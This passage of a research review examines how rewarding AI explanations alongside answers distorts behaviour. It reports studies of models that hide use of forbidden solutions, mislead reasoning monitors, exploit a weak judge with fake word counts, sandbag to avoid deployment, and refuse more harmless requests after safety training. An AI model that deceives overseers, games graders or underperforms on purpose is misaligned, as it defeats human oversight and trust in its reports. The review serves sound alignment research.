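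Kirchner and colleagues deliberately gave convincingness priority. When correctness came first, the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles. A tiny classifier could tell the two apart throughout training, so the verifier could probably succeed by recognising the style rather than finding the mistakes. Under the main reward, the same kind of classifier did little better than chance by the last round. They did not run human checks on the correctness-first version, so it is unclear whether it would have produced legible solutions with a smaller loss of accuracy.

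Rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score eventually made its accuracy collapse, because it learned to give wrong answers that the verifier scored highly. The researchers stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20%. This generally took longer in later rounds, and with larger verifiers the prover's accuracy peaked higher before it fell. A small pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions, although the researchers warn that its design was flawed.

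### Other possible causes of the gap

The two provers differed in more than the reward for legibility, so the 20-point gap does not isolate the effect of that reward. The helpful prover shared its weights with the sneaky one, so the same network spent half its training learning to give wrong answers. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may be the reason.

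Another of their results counts against this as the main cause. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well even though it still played both roles with shared weights, and its solutions were hard to follow. But these rounds ran for a fixed 8,000 steps, while the main experiment stopped each round early, so longer training could also explain the better performance.

The main experiment ended a round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The helpful prover was not necessarily at its most accurate then. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only prover earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to follow. They knew of no principled way to choose when to stop it, so the size of the gap partly depends on where each run stopped.

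The third possible cause is that the prover had to use its working as its explanation. It couldn't try an idea privately, abandon it and then write a clean solution. Kirchner and colleagues say that their estimate may therefore be too pessimistic, and Kim and Lee also suggest that the lack of reasoning before the proof may be a main cause. On this account, the model never finds the good answer, because the reward discourages the untidy work that would have led to it, rather than finding it and choosing another that is easier to explain. A developer still loses accuracy by rewarding the same text as both working and explanation, but could recover some of it without a second model by letting the model think before it writes the explanation.

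### One score for the answer and the explanation

Developers often reward answers and explanations together without meaning to, because a reward model (a model trained to imitate people's preferences) gives the whole response one score. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied what happens when the score is higher for correct answers but lower for explanations that disclose rule-breaking.

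In the maths test, the model answered multiple-choice algebra problems with a "math book" in the prompt that contained the solution to each problem. The researchers told the model not to use the solutions. In a second test, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned somebody's profession, with instructions not to rely on stereotypes. To check whether the model used the forbidden information, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers.

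The researchers trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B by direct preference optimisation. The model wrote ten responses to each question, a reward model ranked them, and training made the highest-ranked response more likely and the lowest-ranked one less likely. In another version, the researchers helped the reward model by adding a confession to certain responses before the reward model scored them. They did this if the model's answer was correct or stereotyped when it had the forbidden information but not when it lacked it. The table gives the results with the larger of two reward models.

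| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward model | Reward model with added confessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, solution in the prompt | 74.8% | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Maths accuracy, solution replaced | 56.7% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| Responses admitting use of the solution | 1.6% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Stereotyped pronouns, profession in the prompt | 60.3% | 65.9% | 62.4% |
| Stereotyped pronouns, profession replaced | 55.6% | 48.4% | 53.0% |
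| Responses admitting use of a stereotype | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.5% |
| Maths explanations hiding use of the solution | 24.8% | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| Pronoun explanations hiding use of the profession | 13.7% | 20.8% | 12.3% |

Training changed the answers as well as the explanations. Maths accuracy rose by 6.8 percentage points when the solution was available but only 1.0 point when it wasn't, so most of the improvement came from using the forbidden solution more. The rate at which the model admitted using it rose by only 2.7 points. In the pronoun test, the profession's influence on the answers grew from 4.8 to 17.6 points, and the model was no more likely to admit it.

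The study doesn't show that rewarding the explanation caused the model to choose different answers, because a reward for correct answers alone would also encourage copying, and no version of the experiment scored only the answer. The clearest effect of scoring the explanation is an incentive not to mention the book. In a separate check on 200 maths problems, the reward model gave lower scores to correct responses that disclosed using the book, but only when the instructions forbade using it.

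The added confessions reduced hidden use in both tests. A check in which every response received a confession showed that the extra sentence alone had little effect. The added confessions also lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 78.3% when the solution was available, which is desirable if the developer wants the model to obey the instruction. The method requires knowing in advance which part of the prompt to remove. The researchers used another language model to detect admissions. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time in the maths test but only 79% in the pronoun test, so the pronoun figures for admissions and hidden use are less certain.

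Pressure on a model's visible reasoning can also change what the model reports without changing what it does. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained while a monitor checked their reasoning kept cheating and wrote reasoning that misled the monitor.

### Reasons change decisions even without a payment

Asking a model for an explanation can change what it does even if nobody scores the explanation. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each moment whether to speak. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time, for example when the group has accepted a wrong fact. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, can decide immediately or write out its reasoning first.

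The table gives the results for 400 moments. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that weights performance on speaking and on silence equally, even though silence is the correct choice much more often.

| Model | Writes reasons first | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should not | Missed a chance to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original model | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
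| Trained to decide directly | No | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained to decide directly | Yes | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, correct decisions only | Yes | 0.520 | 32.9% | 39.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for relying on reasons | Yes | 0.549 | 25.4% | 47.4% |

Writing reasons greatly improved the original model, which otherwise spoke almost every time. But the best model decided without reasoning, and its decisions became much worse when it had to reason first. The published rates correspond to 38 moments when speaking would have helped, of which the best model missed 3 and the original model with reasoning missed 22.

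Those two models also had different training, so the difference between them can't be attributed to explaining alone. Supervised training on the decision improved direct decisions but damaged reasoning. Reinforcement learning preserved the reasoning but brought no clear improvement, partly because it compares eight attempts at the same decision. If all eight choose the same action, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing, even if that action is wrong.

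The last row of the table does test a bonus tied to the reasoning. A correct decision received a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the decision changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short. The difference in results from ordinary reinforcement learning was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so Mendi and Bent treat the two as equal. The bonus didn't make the model rely more on its reasons, either. Cutting the reasoning short tends to make this model go back to speaking every time, whatever the reasoning contains. When the researchers replaced the missing text with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. A model could therefore get the bonus by depending on the presence of some text.

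The reasoning played a part in the decisions. Before it began, the original model's internal activity predicted the decision only slightly better than the text of the conversation did. By the end of the reasoning, that activity predicted the decision almost perfectly. The direct model's decision was already set before it wrote anything. A developer who wants that model's better decisions would have to ask for an explanation afterwards, and that explanation could be made up.

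### Accuracy under other payments

Several other studies trained a model with and without a reward for some quality of its reasoning. *Thyme* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about images and can write code to process them. One version received a bonus when its reasoning was consistent with its answer. *Think Natively* (2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for reasoning and answering in the language of the question. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded a model both for answers that depended on its reasoning and for reasoning that was enough for another model to reach a clear answer without seeing the question.

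| Study | What the payment rewards | Task | Accuracy without the payment | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Convincing a small verifier | Grade-school maths | About 80% | About 60% |
| Kim and Lee | Convincing a small verifier | Grade-school maths | 57.0% | 22.3% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning in one language | Maths and coding | Baseline | Similar in maths, slightly lower in coding |
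| *Think Natively* | Using the language of the question | Problems in several languages | Baseline | Lower |
| *Thyme* | Reasoning consistent with the answer | Seven sets of test scores | 63.6% | 65.7% |
| Qinan Yu and colleagues | Reasoning that is used and sufficient | Logic and other puzzles | Baseline | About the same |

Both large losses come from the prover-verifier game, where being convincing could count for more than being correct. The payments in the other studies had smaller effects. In *Thyme*, the bonus raised six of the seven scores.

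The two language rewards made the output readable to the people who needed it, which may be worth the loss of accuracy. Without its reward, the model in *Think Natively* was more accurate but answered every question in English, so someone who asked in another language might not have been able to use the better answer. Here the developer should count the language of the answer as part of task value, and the drop in accuracy alone overstates the harm.

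### When a payment teaches better work

If a model can reach the right answers in several ways during training, a reward for correctness alone doesn't distinguish between them, so even a small reward for the reasoning can determine which one the model learns. This added reward improves the model's work if it favours a method that also succeeds on new problems.

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards under the same conditions. They trained Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five other kinds. The model could earn each reward only when its answer was correct.

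| What the payment rewards | Accuracy on the kinds of puzzle used in training | Accuracy on new kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond correctness and format | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| The answer changes when the reasoning stops early | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| The answer becomes less likely when the reasoning stops early | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| The answer changes when the reasoning contains an added mistake | 34.5% | 43.0% |
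| The reasoning is enough for another model to reach a clear answer | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| The answer becomes less likely when the steps are in a different order | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The explanation rewards changed accuracy on familiar puzzles by no more than 3.5 percentage points. On new puzzles, accuracy ranged from 7.6 points below to 5.0 points above that of the model trained without an explanation reward. The two rewards based on stopping early left the model less accurate on new puzzles than it was before training, when it scored 37.0%. Accuracy may fall mainly on unfamiliar problems, which may explain why Qinan Yu and colleagues found no loss when they combined one of these two rewards with the reward for sufficient reasoning.

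Xiao Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to how each test changes the reasoning. Stopping early removes information and inserting a mistake adds false information, so a high score can mean that the answer is sensitive to those changes rather than that the model reasoned its way to it. They found that rewarding such scores could make the reasoning less informative and discourage the model from exploring alternatives and correcting itself. Changing the order keeps every step but breaks the argument, so rewarding a high score on this test favors reasoning in which later steps build on earlier ones.

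With this last reward, the model solved 25 more of the 500 test problems, which could partly be luck. But it also had the highest accuracy on new puzzles at each of four other difficulty levels. When a hint in the prompt changed its answer, it mentioned the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other methods. Rewarding reasoning seems to have improved both the model's answers and its explanations of them in this case.

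Earlier evidence came from checking each step of a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues, as showing that supervision of individual steps can improve mathematical reasoning. People labelled the steps of many solutions, and a model was trained on those labels to score the steps of new solutions. In the main tests, this scoring model was used to pick the best of many finished solutions, so the gain shows that sound steps are a good sign of a correct answer, but not what happens when another model is trained to score well.

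If a ten-step solution fails at step seven, rewarding only the answer during training doesn't show where it went wrong, while rewarding each step can still strengthen the first six. But step rewards are harder to collect and, according to the textbook, easier to exploit if they measure the wrong thing.

Judges also seem to be better at noticing bad steps than at recognising the most important good ones. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), critics did well at identifying the steps that determined an incorrect result but struggled with correct solutions. Their success on incorrect solutions may be partly spurious, because the step that states the final answer is often an easy guess. Rewarding a model for avoiding errors is therefore better justified than rewarding it for apparent insight.

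A developer can score a model's reasoning steps by whether they help another model, instead of judging the steps directly. *R2IF* (2026) does this for models that call software tools. A student model receives the reasoning and tries to make the right call, and the reward is the student's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. If the student succeeds 40% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the reasoning, the reward is 0.3. Vague but persuasive reasoning gets little reward, because the score depends on whether the student's call is correct, not on its opinion of the reasoning.

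*Thyme* and *CRoS* rewarded the model only when its answer was correct, which gives further protection. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 + w·e, where e is a score for the reasoning between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets nothing. A method that is right with probability p then has an expected reward of p(1 + w·e). A method that always fails gets zero, so the model never gains by being wrong on purpose, however large w is.

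This rule limits the distortion but does not remove it. At w = 0.5, the weight in *Thyme*, a method that is right 60% of the time but has a reasoning score of zero has an expected reward of 0.6. A method that is right only 45% of the time but has a perfect reasoning score has an expected reward of 0.675, so the reward favors the less accurate method. The chosen method is always at least 1/(1 + w) times as likely to be right as the most accurate one available. That fraction is two thirds at w = 0.5 and about 77% with the bonus of 0.3 in *Why2Speak*.

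The rule also doesn't stop a model from doing unnecessary work on the way to a correct answer. *Thyme* tested a second bonus, for the share of the model's code that ran successfully, and again gave it only when the answer was right. The model wrote more code, but some of it was pointless. It cropped images that were already simple, used code for very easy additions, and produced code blocks that contained only comments.

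## Experiments that give acting and explaining to separate models

A developer can stop explanation rewards from changing an action by training the actor first, on the task reward U(a) alone, and then freezing its parameters. A separate reporter receives the actor's finished output and learns to produce the report m with the highest explanation score E(a, m). The reporter can't change the action, and the weight w drops out because neither model trades one score against the other.

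In the program-repair example, the actor would choose the intricate repair A over the simpler B, and the reporter could score at most 2 for its explanation. Separating the two models protects the quality of the repair, but the developer still has to understand a repair that is hard to explain.

### Asking a predictor what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes an early version of this design. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. A plan that fools the camera while a robber takes the diamond can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the camera would be fooled,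 but the video doesn't show this.

The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The formal problem statement includes two requirements that amount to a test for action distortion. The model with the reporter must answer questions only after producing all its other outputs, and when nobody asks a question, it must do its original task about as well and as quickly as a model without a reporter. This is looser than freezing the predictor, because training may still alter it as long as its performance hardly changes.

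Protecting the predictor doesn't make the reporter honest. People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. A reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge into words gets those questions right, but so does one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video would fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the second reporter because it reproduces those mistakes.

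Rewarding other signs of honesty can fail too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random number to pick one of the stories that fit the video, then answering as if that story were true. The reporter's account would be made up, even though the predictor's forecasts would be as good as before.

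### A frozen solver and a translator

Kim and Lee tested using separate models for solving and explaining on the grade-school maths problems where a single model had lost a lot of accuracy. They trained Llama-2-7B on correctness alone, then froze it and used it as the solver. Another copy of the original Llama model became the translator, which receives the problem and the solver's working and rewrites the solution so that a smaller verifier can check it.

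The rewriting model has two roles, as in the game that Kirchner and colleagues designed. The faithful translator must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to distinguish solutions with correct answers from those with incorrect ones.

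Training ran for eight rounds and used the same kind of restarts and early stopping as the original game. Each new verifier was trained on translations from every round so far, weighting each round twice as heavily as the one before.

Kim and Lee also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game in which the verifier commits to its scoring first and the translator responds. A stable outcome always has three properties, and any translator and verifier with these properties can form one:

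- The faithful translator always gives the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts every faithful translation whose answer is correct.
- The verifier fully rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, including solutions that nobody has tried yet.

The proof starts by noting that a perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier in a stable outcome can't make any on the translations it receives. If some untried wrong solution could get a positive score, the sneaky translator would switch to it. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it would gain by changing it back, because the idealised reward is always higher for an answer that matches the solver's than for one that doesn't. Unlike the theorem for a single prover, this one allows the solver to be wrong on some problems.

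However, the theorem doesn't guarantee clear writing. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy its conditions just by checking the final answer, so the translator could write anything before that answer. Any pressure to write clearly has to come from the verifier's limited ability, which the proof doesn't account for.

Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Accuracy |
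|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| One model that solves and convinces | 22.3% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

Adding the translator changed the number of correct answers by about one. The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it changed the answer about twice.

This result is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator only has to copy a number, and the experiment confirms that training it to be convincing doesn't disrupt the copying. Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no tests with people, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about whether the translations are easy to check.

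One of their samples shows why shorter may not mean clearer. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the translator calculated 126 for today and then added 42 to get 168. In round eight, it calculated 126 and then gave 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave 126. A reader can tell which solution is right only by doing the missing step. The prompt also tells the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't discourage the translator from substituting another argument.

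The gap of almost 35 points between the two-model system and the single model doesn't isolate the benefit of separation. The translator could draw on the solver's complete working, while the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution. The two-model system also trained for a period on correctness alone. The single model's training ended in round four, when its sneaky role failed to become as convincing as its helpful role after eight passes through the data. The evidence comes from one set of easy problems and small models, so it doesn't show whether a translator could keep up with a solver on research mathematics or a large program.

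### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator is supposed to keep those answers. In the idealised game, the translator gets a higher reward when it makes a wrong answer more convincing, so the faithful and sneaky translators are both rewarded for fooling the verifier.

Kim and Lee used a different reward in practice. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the training program rescales the verifier's scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The faithful translator then receives these rewards:

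| Translation | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the solver's answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, scores average or below | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, scores 0.1 above average | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Keeps the answer, scores 1.5 above average | 1.5 | −1.5 |

When the solver is wrong, a very convincing translation earns less than a slightly convincing one, but an unconvincing translation earns the least. With four versions, no score can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so the penalty for being convincing never reaches 2. The translator does best by scoring just above the average of its own attempts. This reward discourages the most persuasive errors, but it doesn't teach the translator to make errors obvious, which would help an overseer more. The theorem assumes that a more convincing translation always earns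 more if it keeps the solver's answer, so it doesn't cover this reward.

The developer also needs to know the correct answers to apply the penalty. These are available when training on school maths, but an overseer most needs an explanation when nobody has an answer key. On a new problem, the translator would have to spot any mistake from the solver's working. It started as a model that could solve fewer than one in ten of the school maths problems, so it may often miss mistakes.

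### Teachers that already have the solution

Another way to reward a separate reporter is to measure whether its explanation helps another model learn. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) at Sakana AI used this idea to improve distillation, in which a student model learns from reasoning written by a teacher model. Developers usually train the teacher to solve problems, but a good solver may explain badly. The researchers instead gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the question and the correct solution, and rewarded it for explaining how to get from one to the other.

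The reward is

student's understanding − λ · surprise.

The training program measures understanding by giving a student model the question and the explanation, then checking the probability the student assigns to the correct solution. It measures surprise by how far the teacher's word-by-word predictions, made with the solution in view, differ from those of a student that has seen only the question and the explanation so far. The number λ sets the weight of the surprise penalty. Both measures combine the average over all the words with the worst single word, so one baffling step still affects the score of a long explanation.

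Without the penalty for surprise, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, which makes the solution very probable but teaches the student nothing. The table shows how 7-billion-parameter students did after learning from different explanations. Each score is the average of three tests in mathematics and science.

| What the student learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.2 |
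| Teacher without the surprise penalty | 34.1 |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 46.6 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |

A student with 32 billion parameters also scored higher with the small teacher's explanations than with DeepSeek-R1's, at 73.2 against 71.5. These leads are modest, and one of the three tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score on that test by 3.3 points.

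A further check by Cetin and colleagues gives better evidence for the reward itself. They used a version of the teacher from before reinforcement learning to generate 16 explanations for each problem, and ranked these by reward. They trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better, with a correlation of over 0.89.

The teacher model is given the solution and can't change it, so rewarding its explanations can't make the answer worse. But its explanations would be a poor guide to how an actor chose an action, because they read like the thoughts of somebody working on the problem for the first time. This is harmless in a lesson, but if the teacher explained another model's action this way, it would be inventing that model's reasoning.

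The reward also works only if the solution is correct. If a developer replaced the solution with an actor's unchecked answer, the teacher would get more reward for making the student confident in that answer, even if it was wrong. *R2IF* avoids this problem by scoring the student's software calls against the correct ones, but that also requires having the correct calls.

### Testing whether the stated reasons matter

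A reporter can match every one of the actor's answers and still give reasons that had no influence on the actor. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to train a separate explainer for a reward model. The explainer sees two responses and which one scored higher, and suggests specific features of the writing that might account for the difference.

He and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and test each feature the explainer suggests. They add the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer suggestions that pass both tests.

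For one reward model, training the explainer to pass both tests raised the share of suggested reasons that did so from 32.3% to 48.4%. The share for GPT-4o, a larger model without this training, was 35.6%. Across three reward models and three explainers, the share after training ranged from 38.0% to 48.4%, so more than half of the suggested reasons still failed at least one test. Some failures may come from the rewriting, since it is hard to add or remove only one feature of a text.

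This kind of test is much more informative than answer-matching, and nobody needs to know the right answer to run it. The developer does have to rerun the actor on altered inputs, which is easy for a reward model that produces one number but harder for an agent that has spent hours working on a program.

### What a separate reporter may not know

An explainer that reads only the actor's output may lack information that the actor used. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps if the explainer is a copy of the model it explains. The study trained only the explainer and kept the target model fixed.

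In one task, the target, Qwen3-8B, answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. In another, the target completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a similar sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict the effect. The table shows how often each explainer was exactly right.

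| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without explanation training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The copy had a clear advantage, but only after training. At describing what the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B represented, a trained copy scored 50.6, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 despite being much larger. Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the acting model, did almost as well as the copy, so an explainer may remain useful after small updates to the acting model.

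Copying the actor and training only the copy gives the reporter much of the actor's knowledge while leaving the actor unchanged. The reporter may not need a full set of weights of its own. Li and colleagues got equally good results when they trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole network. A developer can then store the actor once and switch the adapter off to act and on to explain. Each explanation still takes extra computing time, because the reporter has to read the actor's work and write a second text.

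Separation has another drawback, and this one has no similar technical fix. Training an actor only to be correct doesn't favor solutions that anybody can explain. On a hard problem, even an excellent reporter may find no short, checkable argument for the answer. Separation then lets the developer see both options, but the developer still has to choose between trusting a good answer that nobody can check and accepting a worse one that people can follow.

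### How the distortion can return

The protection lasts only while the reporter's score doesn't affect the actor. Suppose the developer later retrains the actor and adds w times the reporter's score to its reward. The actor then maximises U(a) + w·E*(a), as before, and stops choosing the best repair, A, once w exceeds 1/3, even though it doesn't write the explanation.

Selecting repairs by their explanations can have the same effect without retraining. If the actor proposes all three repairs and the developer uses the one with the best explanation, the developer gets B and loses 2 units of task value. If the developer rejects every repair with an explanation score below 4, A fails and the best remaining choice is C, worth 9. Training the actor on the repairs that passed would then make the loss permanent.

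A developer who never acts on the reports gets little benefit from them, though. In the vault example, the developer asks about the diamond in order to reject plans that lose it. An honest answer is evidence about the plan's value, so using it improves the choice. But if the reporter only predicts what a person watching the video would believe, the search again favours plans that make the diamond merely look safe on camera, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Reports are safe to use in choosing actions only if they stay accurate when the actor searches for actions that produce good reports.

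*Self-CTRL* provides some experimental evidence, although it used one model and trained its explanations and behaviour separately. When training changed only the model's stated rules, the model still answered 97% of a sample of harmless requests. When training changed its behaviour to fit the rules, the figure fell from 99% to 90%, even though the reward penalised unnecessary refusals. This training also cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, so a developer might accept the extra refusals. Some of the added caution may come from the AI judges' general safety standards rather than from the stated rules. *Self-CTRL* acknowledges that such training could discourage effective strategies that are hard to explain.

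Training only the explanations had a different drawback. The model behaved no worse than before, but its explanation could become useless as a warning. For example, one user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The model's rule for requests about human control of AI had become a list of unrelated harms it would not assist with, such as hacking credit card systems. The model wrote the policy, and all eight AI judges agreed that it had followed its rule, although they had been told to reject irrelevant rules.

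He et al. show how a developer can use explanations to improve an actor without rewarding it for being explainable. They searched the explainer's suggestions for features that had little to do with quality, added those features to responses that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better responses. This made the reward model harder to exploit and largely preserved its general ability to judge responses. The explanations helped the researchers find the fault, but human preferences determined which responses the reward model learned to favour.

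## Evidence from training one model with separate rewards for answers and confessions

A developer can also keep a single model and separate only its rewards. OpenAI does this in confession training, which Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. The model first answers a request as usual. Then, in response to a second message, it writes a confession, an account of how well the answer followed the instructions. The answer and the confession are rewarded separately, and the confession's reward depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task can therefore admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

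The confession has two parts. The first lists the goals a good answer should have met and judges whether the answer met each one. The second lists uncertainties, conflicts and judgement calls. Because the same network writes the answer and the confession, it can draw on its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, including reasoning it never put into words. Barak and colleagues expect this to make confessions more accurate, but as of January 2026 they had not yet checked whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's.

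### Why honesty may be the easiest way to earn the reward

Another AI model, the judge, decides whether a confession is honest. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that telling the truth is the easiest way to get a high score from the judge, though they don't claim that the judge is impossible to fool.

Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader then has the higher expected answer reward. Suppose the model could also fool the confession judge half the time by denying the trick. Admitting the trick is easier, since the model can point to the line of code responsible. If the judge accepts this admission 90% of the time, the expected confession reward is 0.9 for admitting the trick and 0.5 for denying it.

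The judge can also check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault. Barak and colleagues argue that the most serious and intentional misbehaviour should be the easiest to confess convincingly. They found that the model was more likely to give a wrong account of a failure caused by confusion than of intentional misbehaviour.

The argument is weaker for faults that the judge would probably miss. If the model says its answer is fine, the judge has to check the whole answer, which may be as hard as grading it. Suppose the judge would notice a well-hidden fault 2% of the time but would misunderstand a truthful description of it 10% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.98 for not mentioning the fault and 0.9 for admitting it. The model might also admit a trivial fault and leave out the serious one, as a reporter does when it describes only what its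 overseer would notice.

A penalty for concealed faults can restore the incentive for honesty. If the model loses L whenever the judge finds one, silence has an expected reward of 0.98 − 0.02L, so honesty earns more once L exceeds 4. But if the judge catches only one such fault in a thousand, L must exceed 99. Giving the judge more computing time than the model would raise the chance of detection. A developer can also plant known faults in training tasks and reward the model for reporting them, but the model may not learn to report faults that nobody planted.

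### Word counts and a weak judge

In one experiment, Barak and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified the number of words in each sentence. For example, one asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths.

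As training continued, the judge caught fewer of the answers that broke the word limits. But the confessions about these answers became more accurate, until they reported nearly every violation. The confession about the chef's letter marked the word counts as not met and noted that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words.

The judge was therefore easy to fool about the answers, but its rewards still made the confessions more honest, as the hypothesis predicts. This fault was an easy test of the method, though, because the model can find it by counting, and even a weak judge can confirm it once a confession gives its location.

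The experiment doesn't show whether the confession reward affected the amount of cheating. The weak judge alone gave the model enough reason to cheat, and Barak and colleagues describe no matching run without the confession reward.

### More admissions, but not always the motive

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training, using tests unlike the training tasks. Each test had its own definition of bad behaviour. A separate judge checked whether the model named the behaviour as the reason it had failed an objective, mentioned it elsewhere, said it was unsure, didn't mention it, or denied it.

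When the behaviour had occurred, training made the model much more likely to name it as the reason for a failed objective instead of just saying it was unsure. Training made little difference in the other cases, because the model's confessions were already mostly right.

A model can improve on this measure by lying less, checking more thoroughly, or committing itself more readily. The last two improvements are useful too, but to show that training makes a dishonest model honest, researchers need to start with a model that lies in its confessions.

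The comparison also measures how often the model confesses after misbehaving, not how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks and admits it half the time. If training raised these figures to 20% and 90%, unreported misbehaviour would fall from 5% of tasks to 2%, and a developer who looked only at the confessions would think the training had succeeded, even though users would get twice as many bad answers.

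Confessions improved in most of the tests but seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

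So the model said what it had done but not why, and a faithful explanation must include the reason. Barak and colleagues got similar results in a related test, in which they gave a monitor the model's confession, its chain of thought or both, and measured how well the monitor detected influences such as a hint in the prompt. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

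### Why adding the rewards would pay for faults

Barak and colleagues' argument for honest confessions depends on faults being easy to verify. If a developer added the confession reward to the answer's reward, that ease of verification would give the model a reason to commit faults and then confess them.

Suppose a model has to repair a program that must meet ten requirements. It can meet all ten, skip one, or fake a test result instead of fixing the program. It always confesses truthfully. The judge accepts "I met every requirement" only 60% of the time, because it can't easily rule out a hidden fault. It accepts an admission of skipping a requirement 95% of the time and of faking a test result 98% of the time. The total reward is the task reward plus w times the chance that the judge accepts the confession.

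| Action | Task reward | Chance that the judge accepts the confession | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement | 1.0 | 60% | 1.12 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Skip one requirement | 0.9 | 95% | 1.09 | 1.375 | 2.80 |
| Fake a test result | 0.5 | 98% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 2.46 |

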